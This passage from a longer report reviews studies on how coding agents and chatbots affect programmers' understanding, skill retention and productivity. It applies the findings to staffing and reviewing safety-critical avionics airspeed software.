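Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half had a coding agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that offered only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1. The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements. Everybody then answered questions about the code they had just submitted:

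| Question | Correct, with agent | Correct, with chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent pieces is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

A reviewer of airspeed code needs to know what each piece is for, not to recognise particular lines as their own, and the agent's users were well behind on questions about purpose. Predicting the effect of a change may matter even more. The groups scored almost the same on that, perhaps because the questions were too easy.

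The students then had 20 minutes to add features to their game with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well. The researchers estimated that starting from the agent's more complete code raised scores by about 18 percentage points, but understanding that code less well lowered them by about 20.

The agent also made it hard to tell weak and strong programmers apart by their finished games. Among students who used the chatbot, those who had done better on a background quiz built better games. Nearly everyone who used the agent built a good game, but the students with stronger backgrounds still understood their code better. A manager who looked only at the games built with the agent couldn't have told which students to trust with a review.

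Working developers show a similar effect when they learn something new. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 of them two short tasks using an unfamiliar Python library for running several jobs at once. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Both groups then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant wasn't significantly faster at the tasks and scored about four points lower out of 27 on the quiz, a gap the paper gives as 17%. The difference was largest on debugging questions, probably because people who worked unaided had run into more errors and had to fix them. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, so the problem wasn't limited to beginners.

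Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write everything took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Four who repeatedly asked the assistant to find and fix their errors took 31 minutes and scored 24%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious participants may have learned more regardless of how they used it. But if the difference is real, people who asked only about concepts understood much more than those who had the assistant write everything, and took only two and a half minutes longer. Anthropic, which sells coding agents, supported the research and had little to gain from this result.

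Both experiments used models from 2024 or 2025, but a better model wouldn't necessarily change the outcome. It would make fewer errors, so its user would have fewer chances to learn from them. Over longer periods the evidence is mixed. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming courses and measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. Students with AI scored 0.76 higher when they could also use it in the exam. When they couldn't, the difference was −0.06, too small to distinguish from zero, so on average AI had no detectable effect on how well students could program unaided.

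### How much experts gain

For a while, the best-known experiment on experts suggested that they would do better without AI. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well and could use AI only on a random selection of them. They took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) notes that they nevertheless believed AI had made them faster.

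That result reflects tools from early 2025 and is now out of date. METR (2026) began a follow-up with 57 developers in August 2025, and its estimates showed developers working faster with AI. The ten developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

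METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from taking part. The follow-up therefore doesn't reliably measure the gain.

Survey estimates are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had judged their speed in the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

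Productivity gains vary widely by setting. In the 14 studies that Maier and colleagues combined, the average gain was 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Neither of the last two differed significantly from zero. All 14 studies appeared by the end of 2025, so they don't cover current agents. Avionics companies have a lot of large, old and heavily checked codebases, so they may still benefit less than a short experiment would suggest.

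Less experienced developers tend to gain more from AI. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a trial with 4,867 developers at three companies, in which AI raised productivity by 26% on average. Most of the gain went to juniors, and senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing. An avionics company that gives the model to its juniors for this reason could worsen an existing shortage of careful review. If juniors write 26% more code and the experts read at the same speed, the experts need 26% more time to review it.

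### Losing practice and refusing to try

A company that gives its experts a model has to worry about both over-reliance and excessive scepticism. An expert who stops writing code may gradually lose the skill that made their judgement valuable. Shen and Tamkin mention a study in which non-technical consultants did data science well with AI but couldn't keep up that performance without it. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton. But the consultants lacked the skill to begin with, so the study doesn't show that experts lose theirs. The METR developers who turned down work without AI are also weak evidence of skill loss. One compared such work to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which suggests a preference for AI, not necessarily an inability to work without it.

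Maier and colleagues call for long-term studies of whether experienced developers lose skill after adopting AI. An engineer who has understood floating-point arithmetic for twenty years is unlikely to forget it in a few months. Familiarity with a particular program is less assured, because engineers don't gain it unless they write the code or read it closely. For example, an expert can know how "not a number" behaves without knowing that the airspeed code compares it with 10.

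Teams can protect both kinds of knowledge while still using the model by having engineers debug some failures unaided and occasionally write a component by hand. This would take up some of the time the model saves, but that is far less serious than discovering during an investigation that nobody understands the software.

Scepticism can do harm too. Andreea Bobu, one of the JARVIS organisers, thought that 811 Crew's resistance to AI had slowed it down. A teaching assistant noticed that students who got no useful answers early on became frustrated and stopped using the models, even for later work where the models might have helped. Professional engineers can do the same, and their opinions of the models quickly go out of date. Somebody who gave up on a 2024 model after it invented a register address hasn't seen what an agent with a simulator can do now. They may also miss faults that a model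 would have found, such as the 105 flaws in mature drone autopilots.

For Level A software, an expert who trusts the model too much is more dangerous than one who is too sceptical, because misplaced trust can let a fault into the aircraft, while scepticism mostly loses time. The best person to direct the model is a sceptic who will change their mind when shown evidence. A company could provide that evidence by running the model on a finished project whose faults it already knows, and letting its engineers see which ones the model finds and how many false alarms it raises.

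*WIP* (Ash and Hu, 2026), a work-in-progress paper on students who debug physical circuits with a model, describes a similar balance. In the sessions that worked, the student led, patiently eliminated several possible causes, and firmly corrected the model when it was wrong about the circuit.

### Matching people to the work

None of these studies involved certified avionics, so the following table is a judgement based on them:

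| Who directs the model | What they must be able to do without it | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|
| A non-expert | Tell whether visible behaviour is right | Prototypes and internal web tools |
| A sensor or flight specialist who doesn't program | Say what the aircraft needs when each sensor fails | Requirements, fault lists and simulator scenarios |
| A junior software engineer, supervised by an expert | Explain what each line does and why it is there | Low-level code and draft tests |
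| An expert avionics engineer | Find faults in the requirements, code and evidence | Any part of the airspeed software, including Level A |

A non-expert can reasonably direct the model when mistakes are easy to see and reverse. The health-care operator's controls are worth copying even in professional teams, but the airspeed software also needs someone who can say what the tests should check.

The sensor specialist may be the most underused person on the list. A model can turn their knowledge of icing and heater wiring into draft requirements and test cases, which used to require a programmer's help. The engineers who planned the Perseverance drives used Claude in much the same way. A software engineer still has to review the specialist's code, because someone who knows how a probe ices up may not know how a compiler will handle a comparison.

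When a company has a junior engineer direct the model, it is also deciding who its experts will be in ten years. A supervisor who measures only finished tasks encourages the junior to have the model write everything. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, that approach was the fastest but left people with little understanding. It would be better to ask the junior to predict what the code will do before running it, and to explain details such as why a counter resets. The supervisor needs time for those conversations, so one expert can't take on an unlimited number of juniors just because each now produces more.

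An expert using a model is the safest choice for Level A software, but where DO-178C requires independence, a second engineer has to verify the work. That engineer should start from the requirement, not from the first engineer's conversation with the model.

Job titles and samples of finished work are poor evidence of who is qualified, since an agent can make a novice's program look like an expert's. A more direct test is to give candidates the airspeed requirement and the thirty lines of C, without a model, and ask what could go wrong. A good candidate for directing Level A work should notice the missing third reading and the iced probes, and explain why the code never flags a source that sends "not a number". Someone who finds only the missing reading may still be a good junior engineer. The company should change the faults from time to time, because candidates will talk to each other.
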